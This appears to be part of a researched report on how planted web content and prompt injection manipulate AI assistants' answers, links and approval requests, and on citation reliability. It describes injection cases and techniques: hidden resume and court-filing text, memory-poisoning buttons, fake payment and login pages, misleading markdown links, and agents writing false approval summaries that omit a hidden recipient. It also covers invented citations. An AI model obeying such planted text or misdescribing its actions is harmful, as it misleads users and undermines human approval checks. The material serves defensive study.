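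The number of misled readers is harder still to estimate, because it also depends on how often assistants retrieve these pages and whether people believe the answers. Khodayari and colleagues measured how many pages contain commands and how often models obey them in one task. Google measured neither. Neither team counted affected users, and the cases described next don't include a count either. Readers therefore can't use these figures to determine *p*, the chance that a particular answer is misleading, in the earlier rule about when checking is worthwhile.

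### Businesses that want to be remembered

Some company blogs have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the reader's own assistant with a request already filled in. Microsoft (2026) found that some of these requests also tell the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source, or to recommend it in future. Many assistants now remember facts and preferences between conversations. If the assistant stores the planted instruction, it may favour the company weeks later in an unrelated conversation, when the user has forgotten the button.

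Unlike in the attacks described earlier, the planted text here reaches the model as the user's own message, so an application that perfectly separated the user's instructions from fetched pages would still follow it.

Microsoft examined 60 days of links from email traffic and found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies, in industries that included health, finance and legal services. Some of the requests put a full advertisement into the assistant's memory. All 31 companies were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. Free software for making such buttons is marketed as a way to improve the chance of being cited in AI answers.

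Microsoft concludes that the technique is already widespread, but 31 companies aren't enough to establish that when it doesn't say how many links it examined. It also doesn't report how many people clicked or how many assistants stored the text. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that several previously reported tricks no longer worked on its own assistant, Copilot. Most assistants have a settings page where users can check their stored memories and delete them.

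### Applicants, authors and a litigant

People have also hidden text in work they expect a machine to judge. In 2025, researchers hid requests for praise in academic manuscripts in case peer reviewers used an LLM. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cite this as one of a small number of real incidents and describe reports of them as largely anecdotal. To get firmer numbers, they examined 196,682 resumes held by hireEZ, a recruitment software company.

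Their detector first looks for text that a person would struggle to see, such as tiny type or white letters on white. An LLM then judges whether someone hid the text to influence screening. The detector flagged 2,030 resumes, or about 1%. The true rate could be lower or higher, although the researchers call this figure a lower bound. Their manual checks suggest that about 86% of the flagged resumes contained a deliberate injection, which would reduce the figure to roughly 0.9%. They also checked 100 resumes that had passed both this detector and another, and found no hidden text. A sample that small can't rule out a rate of up to about 3% among the resumes that passed, and at that rate more resumes with hidden text would have passed than were flagged.

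More than 90% of the flagged resumes contained only hidden material such as lists of skills or phrases copied from the job advert, with no command. The rest, about 140 resumes, or about 1 in 1,400 of the whole collection, tried to instruct the model. Applicants were hiding keywords before LLM screening existed. In the longer of the two sets of resumes, the detector flagged 0.6–0.8% from 2019 to 2023, long enough ago that many of these applicants must have been targeting ordinary keyword searches.

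The paper's abstract reports a noticeable increase "over the past one to two years", but in the results the share peaks and then falls. In the longer set, it reached about 1.2% in 2024 and dropped to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the shorter set, it fell from around 1.5% in mid-2024 to 1.0% in late 2025. The estimated number of such resumes in the shorter set kept rising because applicants sent in more resumes overall.

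According to Duke University's *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, some applicants with flagged resumes may have unknowingly used templates that already contained hidden text. The researchers chose not to test whether the hidden text helped anyone get a job, and their data did not include hiring decisions.

In late July 2026, a plaintiff without a lawyer filed a motion in a Connecticut court with instructions in tiny white type, telling any AI model that read it to agree with him. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* reports that someone at the court noticed unusual white space on the page and found the text. The plaintiff called it an audit of the court's systems. Judge Walter Spader Jr. wrote that the court doesn't use AI to review filings, but that the attempt's failure "does not excuse its impropriety". He let the case continue and ordered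 the plaintiff to submit future filings on paper.

404 Media gave the motion to ChatGPT and asked for a ruling, and ChatGPT ruled against the plaintiff. When asked whether the document contained a prompt injection, ChatGPT replied that it had noticed one and ignored it. One test is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with the low success rates for plain commands in larger tests. The judge expected more attempts and mentioned a recent one in a Brazilian court.

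### Scams that address the assistant

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, by the security company Zscaler, describes two campaigns by people who wanted money or visitors for a fake site. Zscaler's July 2026 roundup also covers them.

One campaign used a fake documentation page for a software library, filled with search terms so that a programmer's AI agent would find it. Hidden text told the agent that buying a $3 developer licence would fix an error. Human visitors saw the same payment options. Zscaler found ten code repositories linked to similar websites, so this was more than one person's experiment. The scammer's cryptocurrency account had received payments, but they were larger than the licence fee, and Zscaler thinks they may come from earlier attacks.

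The other campaign copied the site of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text listed the fake address as DeBank's official one and included an instruction for models to rank it first. A user who asked a model an ordinary question, such as where to log in, could be sent to the fake site.

Zscaler tested both pages on 26 models in a sandbox, where no real money was at stake. Four models made the payment when it gave them a payment tool with no spending limit. On the DeBank page, the results depended on what else the model could read:

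- When the official site was among the pages, no model accepted the fake one.
- With other web pages but not the official site, GPT-5.4 accepted it.
- With only the fake page, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it.

The websites in Zscaler's study were real, but the payments and judgements took place in its own test. Zscaler reports no confirmed victim, though it calls the results "measurable real-world impact". The DeBank result is still useful because it suggests that giving the model a genuine page for comparison can protect its answer even when it also reads the fake page.

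### Flooding the web, or filling a gap

Comparison is harder on subjects that few reliable sources cover, a problem central to a dispute over Russian propaganda in chatbot answers. The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), they republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network. The chatbots repeated the network's narratives in 33% of their answers, Meduza (2025) reported.

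NewsGuard concluded that the network deliberately targets chatbots. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, had already named the tactic LLM grooming, meaning the mass publication of false claims so that models learn them in training or find them in searches. One piece of evidence for deliberate targeting is that the sites seem to have few human readers. The Decoder cites traffic data showing that one of them gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, written by the people who coined the term and published in Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, makes a more cautious claim about motive, describing only a "potential intent" to influence chatbots.

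In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) disagree with NewsGuard's explanation. Working from Manchester and Bern, they gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims. In the results quoted by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites. Alyukov and colleagues argue that chatbots refer to these sites because of data voids, subjects on which a search finds few results from legitimate sources.

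The 33% and 5% figures aren't directly comparable. NewsGuard chose stories that the network was known to have spread, while Alyukov and colleagues used different prompts and fewer chatbots, and describe their analysis as small-scale. Neither set of prompts is a sample of what people ordinarily ask, so neither percentage measures the share of everyday answers that contain propaganda.

The two explanations also fit together better than the dispute suggests. If *k* is the number of planted pages on a subject and *n* the number of other pages, the planted share is

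*k* / (*k* + *n*)

Twenty planted pages make up 2% of the total when there are 980 others and 50% when there are 20 others. Search engines rank pages instead of drawing them at random, so this share is only a rough guide to what a chatbot reads. NewsGuard emphasises a large *k* and Alyukov and colleagues emphasise a small *n*, but a propagandist can choose subjects where *n* is already small. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) refers to earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be doing this. A commentary in Lawfare attributes some chatbot errors to deliberate manipulation and others to stories that had already spread widely through fringe outlets.

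We can't tell which explanation is right just because a chatbot cited a Pravda site. A better test would compare similar false claims that the network promoted equally hard, some on subjects with plenty of reliable coverage and some on subjects with very little. If chatbots repeated only the claims on poorly covered subjects, more reporting on those subjects would help, whatever the network's motive. If they repeated both kinds equally often, search engines and chatbot developers would have to filter out the network's sites.

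## Can a manipulated answer control what the reader sees beyond its claims?

Besides claims, an answer has headings, links, pictures and tables, which readers use to judge what is official and where to click. Planted text can affect these too when the application renders the model's output, that is, draws it on the screen.

### How text becomes a screen

A model produces only text. To make a link or a table, it writes markup, ordinary characters that the application interprets as formatting. In Markdown, a simple markup language that many assistants use, asterisks around a word make it bold and vertical bars separate the columns of a table. A link is a label in square brackets followed by an address in parentheses. The application shows the label in blue and hides the address.

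Some applications let the model produce more than formatted text. ChatGPT, for example, can create small programs with buttons and forms. OpenAI runs these programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that detects unexpected communication with the outside and asks the user for consent.

The application displays the model's whole answer in its own style. Suppose an email program shows each summary in a white panel under the company's logo. If the sender planted a command in the email, he may have dictated the summary's last sentence, yet it appears in the same typeface and panel as the rest, with nothing to show that it came from him. The original email would have given the reader some clues, such as an odd sender address or clumsy spelling, but the summary leaves these out.

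### Warnings and phone numbers

*Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes a demonstration using Google's Gemini assistant in Gmail. When the recipient opened an ordinary-looking email and clicked "Summarize this email", the summary ended with a warning that their Gmail password was no longer safe and a phone number to call. The sender had written the warning, along with a command to include it, in text that Gmail displayed as blank space. The email contained no links or attachments that might have made a spam filter or a careful reader suspicious.

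Google responded that it had updated its models to recognise such commands and block phishing links (links to sites that steal passwords), according to Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025). Blocking links would not have stopped this demonstration, which used a phone number. Google also said it had seen no evidence of real attacks of this kind (TechBriefly, 2025).

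Figueroa suggests scanning the model's output for phone numbers, web addresses and urgent security language, and flagging or removing any matches. That would catch the false warning, but it would also catch the phone number in a good summary of an email from a plumber or a hospital, because a filter can't identify a number's owner from its digits.

False phone numbers in search answers have cost people money. In August 2025 the Washington Post reported that a real estate developer had searched Google for the customer service number of the cruise company Royal Caribbean. According to Slashdot's *Google's 'AI Overview' Pointed Him to a Customer Service Number*, he called the number in Google's AI-written answer, talked to a knowledgeable representative and gave his credit card details. The number belonged to an impostor, and the next day he found suspicious charges on the card. The reporter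 found the same number listed for other cruise lines, including Disney and Princess, in both Google and ChatGPT.

This was probably evidence manipulation, not a hidden command. In the Post's article, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, OpenAI said many of the web pages behind ChatGPT's answer appeared to be gone, and that its information can take time to update after pages are removed. TechSpot's *New scam uses Google AI search results to trick travelers* reports that Google removed the examples the Post had flagged and said it was working on "rarer queries like these". Removing one number does little to stop a scammer from publishing another.

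The risk is greatest when the phone number a user wants doesn't exist. Android Central's *Google's AI Overviews led users astray* describes a user who searched for the phone number of Swiggy, an Indian delivery company, after an order went missing. The person who answered the call asked the user to share their screen and accept a request for money. Swiggy's grocery service, which had handled the order, offers support only by chat, so every page that listed a phone number for it was wrong, and an assistant could not have found a correct number by comparing them.

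A false number doesn't prove that anyone manipulated the answer. Willison (2024) discusses a man who found a suspicious number through Google and asked Meta's assistant whether it was a Facebook help line. The assistant said it was a legitimate support number. Nobody had planted this reply; the model made it up. Asking an assistant is therefore a poor way to check a phone number. A bank card, an invoice or the company's own app is a better source, although the cruise customer said he couldn't find the number in Royal Caribbean's app.

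### Links

A link adds a second problem, because the reader sees its label rather than the address it opens. In an experiment in *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), a user asked Gemini about his meetings, which brought planted text into the conversation. Nothing seemed wrong until he thanked Gemini, which then recommended investing in a project on Kickstarter, a fundraising site, and gave him a clickable link. An outsider had chosen the project, and the same method could produce a link to a fake login page.

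A link's label can hide its destination. *Exploiting Markdown Injection in AI agents*, from the security company Checkmarx, shows how planted text could make an assistant display "click here" over an address that an attacker controls. The address can contain information from the conversation. Websites normally record the address each visitor requests, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains, so a single click can send that information to the site's owner.

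Checkmarx reported the problem to Google in October 2025. Four days later, Google closed the report as "Won't Fix (Infeasible)", saying the issue was not severe enough to track as a security bug. Microsoft also declined to treat a related demonstration in Copilot Chat as a vulnerability, saying that it required several unusual steps by the user and did not work reliably. Checkmarx did not expect Microsoft to change how links work either. The companies have a point, since any email or web page can contain a misleading link. But users may trust a link more when it comes from their own assistant, and Checkmarx argues that companies that leave users to manage this risk should at least warn them about it.

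### Cleaning the output

An application can inspect the model's text before displaying it. The simplest method is to remove the markup, leaving only plain words without large headings, clickable buttons or misleading labels. Google stopped showing clickable links in summaries of log files after Tenable, another security company, reported flaws in several Gemini products, according to OffSeq's *Researchers Disclose Google Gemini AI Flaws Allowing Prompt Injection and Cloud Exploits*. People who read log summaries can manage without links, but a search assistant can't remove all its links so easily because readers need them to open the cited pages.

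Another option is to remove only suspicious links. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes how Gemini replaces an unsafe address in a summary with the words "suspicious link removed". Gemini identifies these addresses partly through Google Safe Browsing, a service that lists dangerous websites. Checkmarx points out that somebody must recognise a site as malicious before it is listed. An attacker can register a new site and use it before that happens.

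Remote images can leak data without a click because the browser contacts an image's address as soon as it displays the image. Gemini therefore does not display images from outside addresses.

According to Gend, OpenAI checks whether an address was already public by comparing it with an index of the web kept separate from users' conversations. If the exact address is in the index, ChatGPT can open the page automatically. Otherwise, the user may see a message that the link is "not verified" and may contain information from the conversation. This check works well against leaks because an address containing someone's private details is unlikely to be in a public index. It does much less against fraud because a scammer's website can also be public.

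Applications can also show where a link leads before opening it. The security blog Embrace The Red describes this in Colab, Google's tool for writing and running code, where links from the assistant first pass through a Google page that displays the destination. However, the link itself then begins with Google's address, which could reassure someone who only glances at it. The destination can also have a genuine address and still be unsafe. One of the blog's examples is a link straight into a Google Meet video call, where the caller might be a scammer.

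Google calls link cleaning a deterministic defence, meaning it follows fixed rules that the company can update quickly through settings. These rules are predictable but apply only to the form of the output, so a false warning in plain words, with a phone number, can pass every check on links and images.

### Characters that readers can't see

Planted text can also use characters that don't appear on screen. In a case reported by Android Authority, the researcher Markopoulos gave Gemini an instruction hidden this way, and Gemini then recommended a malicious website as a good place to buy a discounted phone. To the user, this looked like an ordinary shopping tip. Google reportedly dismissed the issue as not a security bug.

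Invisible characters can also distort the output. A long run of blank characters can push a sentence off the bottom of a small window, and certain control characters make text appear in a different order from the one the computer reads. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) tested this in *Approve What, Exactly?* on software for the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting assistants to outside tools. They sent a confirmation request made up mostly of such characters, and it reached the user's program unchanged. A program can fix this fairly easily by replacing the blanks with a visible note of how many there were, limiting the length of each field and letting the reader expand it. OpenClaw, the open-source assistant mentioned earlier, already makes invisible characters visible in its approval requests.

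### What the answer leaves out

An answer can mislead even when every sentence in it is true. In Greshake and colleagues' early test, a planted command made Bing Chat avoid *The New York Times*. If it had left the newspaper out without explanation, each sentence could still have matched its source, and nothing in the answer would have shown the reader that something was missing. Cleaning the output can't restore facts that were left out.

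Kodathala and colleagues tested an omission directly. In their example, a user asks an agent to email a report to his boss. The agent, under an attacker's control, adds a second recipient to the draft as a blind copy. When it asks the user for approval, it correctly describes the boss's address, the file name and the subject but leaves out the second recipient.

The team showed this description to 15 current language models acting as approvers, and all 15 approved it. The same models all rejected a version that ordinary program code had written from the email itself, with both recipients in the title. One model had approved the first version because "The action matches the user's request exactly", and it rejected the second because the user had never asked for the extra recipient.

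Program code can reveal this omission because an email has a complete list of recipients, but there is no such list of the facts that a news summary or product comparison should contain. The application could show which pages it read but did not use, though someone would still have to judge whether those pages mattered.

An outsider can also change what an answer leaves out by changing what it discusses. In *Security of Deep Research Agents*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted material that contained no commands but introduced a made-up measure for comparing the options. In simulated research runs, the attacker's choice ranked first in 16–28% of reports. A report that devotes its space to an invented measure has less room for the criteria on which that choice does badly. Luo and colleagues add that readers may find a single corrupted conclusion harder to notice among dozens of correct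 citations.

### Approving one thing and getting another

Many assistants ask for permission before they send money, delete files or run commands. Companies rely on this step to guard against manipulation, but in many products the model itself writes the request. Checkmarx used this weakness in an attack it named Lies-in-the-Loop. Weng (2026) explains in *What You Approve Is What Executes* that the user approves a harmless description, and the computer runs a different, dangerous command. The attacker may get the model to write a false summary, or surround the real command with so much harmless text that it scrolls out of view.

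According to Weng, the companies that received Checkmarx's report considered the attack outside the threats their products were meant to resist. This is hard to reconcile with the safeguard's purpose, which is to have the user stop the model when someone has misled it. In that situation, the model's own description is the least reliable information available.

Google did fix a related problem in Gemini CLI, a command-line tool for programmers. The tool normally asks before running a command, unless the user has exempted that command. SC Media's *Google fixes Gemini CLI flaws that risked silent data exfiltration* reports that the security company Tracebit combined two flaws to run commands without the user's permission or knowledge.

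Even an honest request can contain too little information. In Kodathala and colleagues' test of the Model Context Protocol software, requests to pay 10 units and 10,000 units to an account produced identical messages, and both payments went through after the user's side accepted. The test shows what can happen when a developer handles a sensitive request with a simpler method than the one the protocol's designers direct developers to use.

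### Showing people exactly what they approve

Security engineers faced this problem long before LLMs, and one of their solutions is a trusted path, a channel between a person and trusted software that other programs can't alter or imitate. A web browser's address bar follows a similar principle. A fraudulent page can copy a bank's login form perfectly, because it controls the area below the bar, but it can't make the bar show the bank's address. Some devices for storing cryptocurrency have their own screen so that the owner can check a payment there, in case someone has taken over the computer.

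A related rule from digital signatures is called "What You See Is What You Sign". European payment rules from 2018 contain a version of it. The payer must see the amount and the recipient, and the approval code works only for that amount and recipient.

Weng applies both ideas to AI agents. Let *A* be the action that an agent is about to take, such as sending a particular email. Let *R*(*A*) be a description that ordinary program code produces from *A*, and *H*(*A*) a hash, which is a short digital fingerprint that changes if any detail of *A* changes. The approval then works like this:

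1. A program outside the agent's control intercepts *A* before anything happens.
2. That program shows the user *R*(*A*), in a place where the agent can't write.
3. If the user approves, the program stores *H*(*A*).
4. When the agent tries to carry out an action *A*′, the program allows it only if *H*(*A*′) = *H*(*A*).

The second step makes a false summary useless because the description doesn't depend on what the agent wrote. The fourth step prevents the agent from replacing the action after the user has agreed to it. The application may still display the agent's explanation if it labels the explanation as unverified and keeps it separate from the description.

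Kodathala and colleagues built and tested a system of this kind. With a simulated approver that compares the request with the task, attacks based on a false description succeeded 54% of the time when the agent wrote the request and 3% when program code wrote it. Across all test cases, 15 language models acting as approvers caught 30% of attacks with the agent's descriptions and 98% with the program's. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of an oddity in the test material. Using a separate phone for approval instead of a trusted window on the same computer made no measurable difference, so the improvement came mainly from having program code write the request. No people took part, and a tired person might do much worse than a model that reads every line.

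Developers don't get this protection automatically. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten toolkits for building agents and found that those with structured approval requests leave the requests' appearance to the developer. None of the seven approval mechanisms they could test for flooding limited how many requests an agent could raise at once. In their own system, which has such limits, an agent that kept asking still got a harmful action past a simulated human 45–60% of the time.

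Program code must also show the right details. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a set of rules for purchases by AI agents, ties each approval to the seller's unique ID. But its sample approval screen displays a name that the seller chooses, so two sellers can look the same. The payment goes to the account specified in the approval, but the user may have misunderstood whose account that is.

Computer commands are harder to describe than emails or payments because a short command can start a program whose effects nobody can predict from its name. Weng's prototype therefore asks the user to approve any command it can't establish is safe. In tests on 1,330 known ways of misusing ordinary programs, it let 10.0% through without a warning. On 28,798 examples of normal use, it marked 87.0% as impossible to assess, so the user would have to approve each of those.

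At Weng's rates, users would get a very large number of approval requests. If 1 in 1,000 commands is an attack (an invented figure), 1,000 commands produce 999 × 0.87 = 869 needless requests and 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 justified ones. The user would see about 970 harmless requests for every dangerous one, and would probably stop reading them. The real ratio depends on which commands people use most, but a collection of examples gives rare commands as much weight as common ones. Trusting more programs would reduce the number of requests, but most abuses in Weng's test involve programs that people have good reason to trust. Exact approval requests are therefore best suited to actions with a few clear details, such as a payee and an amount.

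Google already asks Gemini users to confirm some risky actions. In its example, a user asks to delete all of Saturday's events, and Gemini lists the three events it found before deleting anything. Google does not explain whether the model or ordinary code writes this list, and users would need to know that to rely on it.

### The same email on two screens

Protected areas can also help with answers that don't ask for approval. When Google's defences find a malicious instruction in a document, Gemini withholds its response and the application displays a yellow security banner. OpenAI attaches "Elevated Risk" labels to certain ChatGPT features that connect to outside networks. The application displays both notices, so planted text can't remove them. Planted text can still imitate their wording inside an answer, so readers need a way to tell real notices from imitations.

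In an invented example, an email announces a new time and room for a workshop. The sender has hidden a command in it to end any summary with a security alert, a phone number and a link labelled "Secure my account", and the model follows the command. The first application below renders everything the model writes, and the second keeps its own notices separate from the model's text.

| Part of the screen | Renders everything | Separates its own notices |
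|---|---|---|
| Workshop details | Two bullet points | Two bullet points |
| "Security alert" | Large bold heading | Plain text, the same size as the rest |
| "Secure my account" | Blue link, address hidden | Full address, not clickable |
| Phone number | Tap to call | Plain digits |
| Frame around the summary | Company logo | Border with the words "Written by AI from this email" and the sender's address |
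| Account warnings from the company | Could appear anywhere | Only in a fixed strip outside the border, which now reads "No alerts" |

The model's output is the same on both screens. On the first, the alert looks like a message from the company. On the second, the reader can see that the alert came from the summary of a stranger's email and that the strip for real alerts is empty.

The benefit of the strip can be put in numbers. Let *g* be the number of genuine account warnings that appear inside summaries, per million summaries, and *f* the number of false ones. The chance that a warning inside a summary is genuine is

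*g* / (*g* + *f*)

If *g* is 4 and *f* is 1, the chance is 80%, and a sensible reader would take the warning seriously, which helps the scammer. If the company promises never to put account warnings inside summaries, *g* and the chance are both zero, however few false warnings there are. The reader can then ignore any account warning in a summary without judging how convincing it looks.

The promise helps only readers who know about it. Even if a company already keeps its warnings out of summaries, a reader who hasn't been told this will still think a warning there could be real. A panicked reader may also call the number without looking at the strip. The application can reduce this risk by also removing security warnings from summaries, though this will sometimes delete a sentence from a genuine email about a bank account.

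Separation doesn't help the reader judge the rest of the summary. If the sender had planted a wrong time for the workshop instead of a false alert, both screens would show it as the same plain bullet point.

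## What does a citation prove?

No screen design can stop an ordinary sentence from being false. Search assistants deal with this mainly by citing sources, so that readers can check a sentence for themselves. A link after a sentence looks like a single assurance, but it raises four separate questions:

1. Does the cited page exist?
2. Does the page say what the answer claims? This is citation support.
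3. Did the model take the claim from that page, or did it attach the citation afterwards? This is citation faithfulness.
4. Is the claim true?

An answer can be wrong even when the source it cites exists, supports it, and was what the model relied on. Suppose someone asks an assistant whether a filter jug will remove lead from tap water. The assistant recommends a particular jug and cites a review. The review exists, it praises the jug, and the model relied on it. But the manufacturer wrote the review, and the jug barely removes any lead.

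### Does the page exist?

Models sometimes invent their references. In the 2023 case Mata v. Avianca, a judge sanctioned a New York lawyer for filing a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had made up. Assistants that search the web still sometimes invent references, even though they have real addresses to cite.

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the addresses that ten commercial products cited in answers to a set of 100 research questions. If an address returned an error or no connection, they looked it up in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. An address with an archived copy was stale, meaning that the page once existed and had gone offline. They classed an address with no archived copy as hallucinated, because it had probably never existed. These are five of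 the ten products:

| Product | Addresses tested | Didn't open | Probably invented | Once existed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

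Gemini's deep-research reports contained 113 addresses on average, so about 15 addresses per report had probably never existed.

Rao and colleagues report that deep-research products invent 10.7% of the addresses they cite, compared with 4.8% for ordinary search assistants. The difference comes from Gemini, which supplied nearly three quarters of the deep-research addresses. OpenAI's deep-research product invented 3.5%, less than the average search assistant. Rao and colleagues suggest that it may cite only pages it has visited, though they couldn't check this from outside.

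The last column of the table gives a clue about how a product produces its citations. A product that searches will sometimes cite a page that has since gone offline, and an archive may still have a copy. For GPT-4o search preview and three other OpenAI models, none of the dead addresses had an archived copy, as we would expect if the models were writing addresses from memory. This is weak evidence, because each of these models had only a few dozen dead addresses at most.

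In a second test, three models answered expert-written questions from 32 fields and cited 168,021 web addresses. GPT-5.1 cited more addresses per question than Gemini 2.5 Pro (46 versus 11), but a larger share of them didn't open (8.5% versus 4.2%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 varied most between fields: 4.0% of its addresses didn't open in mathematics, compared with 17.4% in healthcare and medicine.

Rao and colleagues call their rates of invented addresses lower bounds, but the rates could also be too high because the archive never saved some real pages. If one of these pages goes offline, the method counts its address as invented. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

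Dead links are fairly easy to fix. Three models corrected their own citations using a program that tests a link and looks it up in the archive. The share of confirmed dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program couldn't classify another 10–20% of links, often because of paywalls or blocks on automated visitors. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, used the program but kept proposing addresses the program had already flagged.

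The program tests only whether a link opens, so a model could pass by replacing an invented address with a real page unrelated to the claim.

### Does the page say what the answer claims?

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defines two measures of citation support. Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that are fully supported by their citations. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they accompany. Each sentence counts as one statement, however obvious, unless it says nothing about the outside world, as in "Would you like to learn more?"

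Suppose the assistant's answer about filter jugs has five sentences and six citations to five pages, A to E:

| Sentence | What the cited pages say | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead gets into tap water from old pipes, mainly in homes built before 1970. | A mentions old pipes but gives no date | No | 0 of 1 |
| Boiling water doesn't remove lead. | A doesn't mention boiling; B says this | Yes | 1 of 2 |
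| Some filter jugs reduce both lead and chlorine. | C covers only lead; D covers only chlorine | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| A filter usually lasts about two months. | No citation | No | none |
| The ClearJug removes more lead than any other jug. | E says this | Yes | 1 of 1 |

Three of the five sentences have full support, so

recall = 3 / 5 = 60%

Precision requires a rule for partial support. A citation that supports only part of a sentence counts if the sentence's citations together support all of it and none of them does so alone. Pages C and D therefore both count. Page A's citation in the first sentence doesn't, because nothing supports the date. Let *F* be the number of citations with full support, *P* the number of partial ones that count, and *N* the number of all citations. Then

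precision = (*F* + *P*) / *N* = (2 + 2) / 6 = 67%

An answer needs both high recall and high precision. Liu and colleagues point out that an answer could have high recall by citing every page on the internet after every sentence, but its precision would be very low. An answer with ten claims and a single citation, which supports one of them, would have 100% precision but only 10% recall.

Researchers differ on what counts as support. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a paper on training deep-research agents, an LLM judge accepts a citation if the quoted extract supports "some key points" of the sentence. By that standard, Page A's partial support for the first sentence would count, and the same answer's precision would rise to 5 / 6 = 83%. A company's claim of 83% precision therefore means little unless the company explains what it counts as support.

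Liu and colleagues had 34 people judge answers to 1,450 questions from four search assistants of early 2023 (Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat). On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences in the answers (recall), and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (precision). Answers that people found more helpful tended to have less accurate citations (correlation −0.96). Liu and colleagues suspected that some assistants copied sentences almost word for word from their sources. Copied sentences usually match the source but often don't answer the question well.

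Those results are now dated, and newer audits divide the problem differently. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) evaluates 14 models on whether a cited link opens, whether the page is on topic, and whether the facts in the answer match the page. The models differed most, and did worst, on matching the facts. As they searched more, their factual accuracy fell, while the other two measures stayed about the same. So a reader who clicks a link and finds a working page on the right subject has learned little about whether it supports the claim. A product that advertises hundreds of searches may be less accurate than one that makes only a few.

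An average also hides which claims have support. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about how long the character Gabby is in a coma in *The Choice*. The answer has citations for the words "novel" and "the choice", which only repeat information from the question, but none for the length of the coma, three months, which is all the user asked about.

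### Did the model use the page?

A model can cite a page that agrees with its answer without having relied on that page. In another of Wallat and colleagues' examples, someone asks for the capital of Germany. The model has the answer, Berlin, from its training, and then searches the retrieved pages for something to cite. It may choose a page that says Berlin is the capital, or one about Berlin's nightlife because the word "Berlin" appears there. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation.

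Under their definition, a citation of page *a* for a statement *s* is faithful if

- *a* is among the pages that the application retrieved,
- *a* supports *s*, and
- *a* had a causal effect on the model's producing *s*.

Nobody can tell from the answer alone whether the model used the cited page, because a model that ignored the page could have written the same sentence with the same link.

Some applications can't produce faithful citations because they write the whole answer first and then run a separate search for pages to attach to it. Wallat and colleagues call these citations unfaithful by design. Other applications have the model cite its sources as it writes, which makes faithful citations possible but doesn't guarantee them. In the team's experiment, which used models that are now old, up to 57% of citations were post-rationalised.

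A citation is weaker evidence for a claim if the model chose the page because it agrees, even if the page does support the claim. Suppose a model states a claim from memory and then searches for a page that supports it. On a popular subject, it might find one for 95% of its true claims and 60% of its false ones (these figures are invented). The likelihood ratio is then 0.95 / 0.6, or about 1.6, so the citation should change the reader's opinion only slightly.

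One way to test faithfulness is to remove part of what the model read and see whether the answer changes. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, turned this idea into a general method:

1. Give the model the full text and record its answer.
2. Remove a random selection of sentences from the text and calculate the probability that the model would now give the same answer.
3. Repeat this with other random selections.
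4. Fit a simple formula that predicts the probability from the sentences that remain.

If *f* is the probability of the original answer, the formula is

log( *f* / (1 − *f*) ) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ

where *v*ᵢ is 1 if sentence *i* is still in the text and 0 if it is not, and *b* is a constant. The weight *w*ᵢ estimates how much sentence *i* contributed to the answer. Most answers depend on only a few sentences, so the fitting method sets most weights to zero, which reduces the number of repetitions needed. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 repetitions were enough for a text of 98 sentences. The same method works for a single statement within an answer.

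Removing one sentence at a time would be simpler, but it can miss the influence of two sources that say the same thing. Suppose the model recommends the ClearJug with probability 0.9 if it reads at least one of two favourable reviews and 0.1 if it reads neither. Removing either review alone leaves the probability at 0.9, so each seems to have had no influence. With random removal, both reviews are sometimes missing. The average probability is then 0.9 when the first review is present and (0.9 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.5 when it is absent, which reveals its influence. This matters for detecting planted text because an attacker may well put the same claim on several pages.

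A removal test can also reveal a source that the answer doesn't cite. If a hidden sentence on a web page caused a recommendation, deleting that sentence would change the answer, even if the model cited another page or none at all. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that their method consistently identified planted text of this kind. The test shows only that the text influenced the answer, and a person must still decide whether that influence was legitimate.

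### The smallest text that gives the same answer

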